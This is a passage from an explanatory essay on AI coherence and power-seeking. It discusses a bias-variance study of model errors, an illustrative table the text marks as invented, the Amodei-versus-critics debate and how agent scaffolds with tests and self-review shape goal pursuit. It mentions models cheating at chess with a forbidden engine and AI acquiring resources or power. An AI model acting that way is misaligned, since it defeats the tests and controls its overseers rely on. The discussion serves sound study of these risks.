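The researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, software repair tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short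 ones. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have reasoned carefully and reached the same conclusion each time.

Model size had mixed effects on coherence. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

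Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure needs careful interpretation because it is a share of the error, not an amount. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 2 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
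| Average of six answers from the stronger model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The stronger model is three times as incoherent as the weaker one by this measure, even though its answers are closer to the target on average and vary less. Someone who feared a competent maximiser would worry more about the stronger model. The last row shows another of the study's results, that averaging several answers makes the combined system more coherent, because it divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias.

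The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The researchers believe the training objectives were about right for these tasks, but they warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could make up most of the error as models improve. The cheating in chess tests may be an example, because a model that used the forbidden engine in every game was making the same error consistently.

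### Two readings of the evidence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the first reading. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he argues that confident predictions of disaster rest on hidden assumptions, including that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says his company's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complex, and that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often tidy arguments about them turn out to be wrong. He still thinks AI might seek power, but by less predictable routes, and he wants developers to guard against it.

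Critics reply that the case for expecting power-seeking has always rested on a claim about the world, not on the psychology of today's models. Almost any difficult task is easier with the strategies that Omohundro predicted, so a system that is good enough at finding ways to succeed will find them. On this view, today's models seem harmless because they are still weak, and if one company builds a capable system that ignores these strategies, another can build a stronger one that uses them.

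Amodei's defenders answer that a model can notice a strategy without adopting it. A programming model may be able to explain why seizing more computers would help it finish its work and still just write the code, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the chance that the code gets written. People often work this way too. An experienced electrician mostly does what has worked before, without deriving each step from a goal. But the critics can point out that people could not have reached the Moon by habit alone, and that developers are now training models for long projects in which habit is not enough.

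The measurements mostly support Amodei's description of the models that researchers tested. Those models left abilities unused, followed distractions and made scattered errors. The consistent preferences reported in *Utility Engineering* are the main evidence against it. These results don't settle what stronger systems will do. But unless the critics say in advance how capable a system must be before it seeks power, they can dismiss every well-behaved model as not yet capable enough.

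### Models, tools and checks

The third premise partly holds again, because people now rarely use a language model alone for long tasks. In a typical programming agent, a model proposes a change to software, a separate program runs the tests, and a second model may review the result before a person approves it. The agent can also use a search engine or a calculator. These checks resemble the way Watson checked its candidate answers before it buzzed. The arrangement also fits Drexler's picture of services that perform tasks for one another.

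The resemblance does not make the second premise true. The tests and reviews in a programming agent all push towards code that passes. If the model's mistakes are scattered, these checks catch many of them, and the whole system pursues its task more steadily than the model would alone. Assembling a system from parts can therefore make it more goal-directed, even towards the wrong goal if the tests reward the wrong thing.

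The parts are also less independent than Watson's were. Different researchers built Watson's scorers to use different kinds of evidence, so one could often make up for another's mistake. A developer today may use the same language model to write the code, review it and plan the next step. If that model has a consistent blind spot, it will miss the same problems when it reviews the code as when it writes it, just as averaging many answers that share a bias doesn't remove the bias.

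The largest difference is that Watson's strategy component could not draw on Watson's library, while the model that chooses a modern agent's next action has been trained on text about electricity, companies and computer security, and can use all of that knowledge. Developers can still restrict what the agent can do. A company that only wants its code reviewed can give the model no access to money or other machines, but if it wants one system to run a whole business, it has to connect the model to bank accounts, suppliers and servers.
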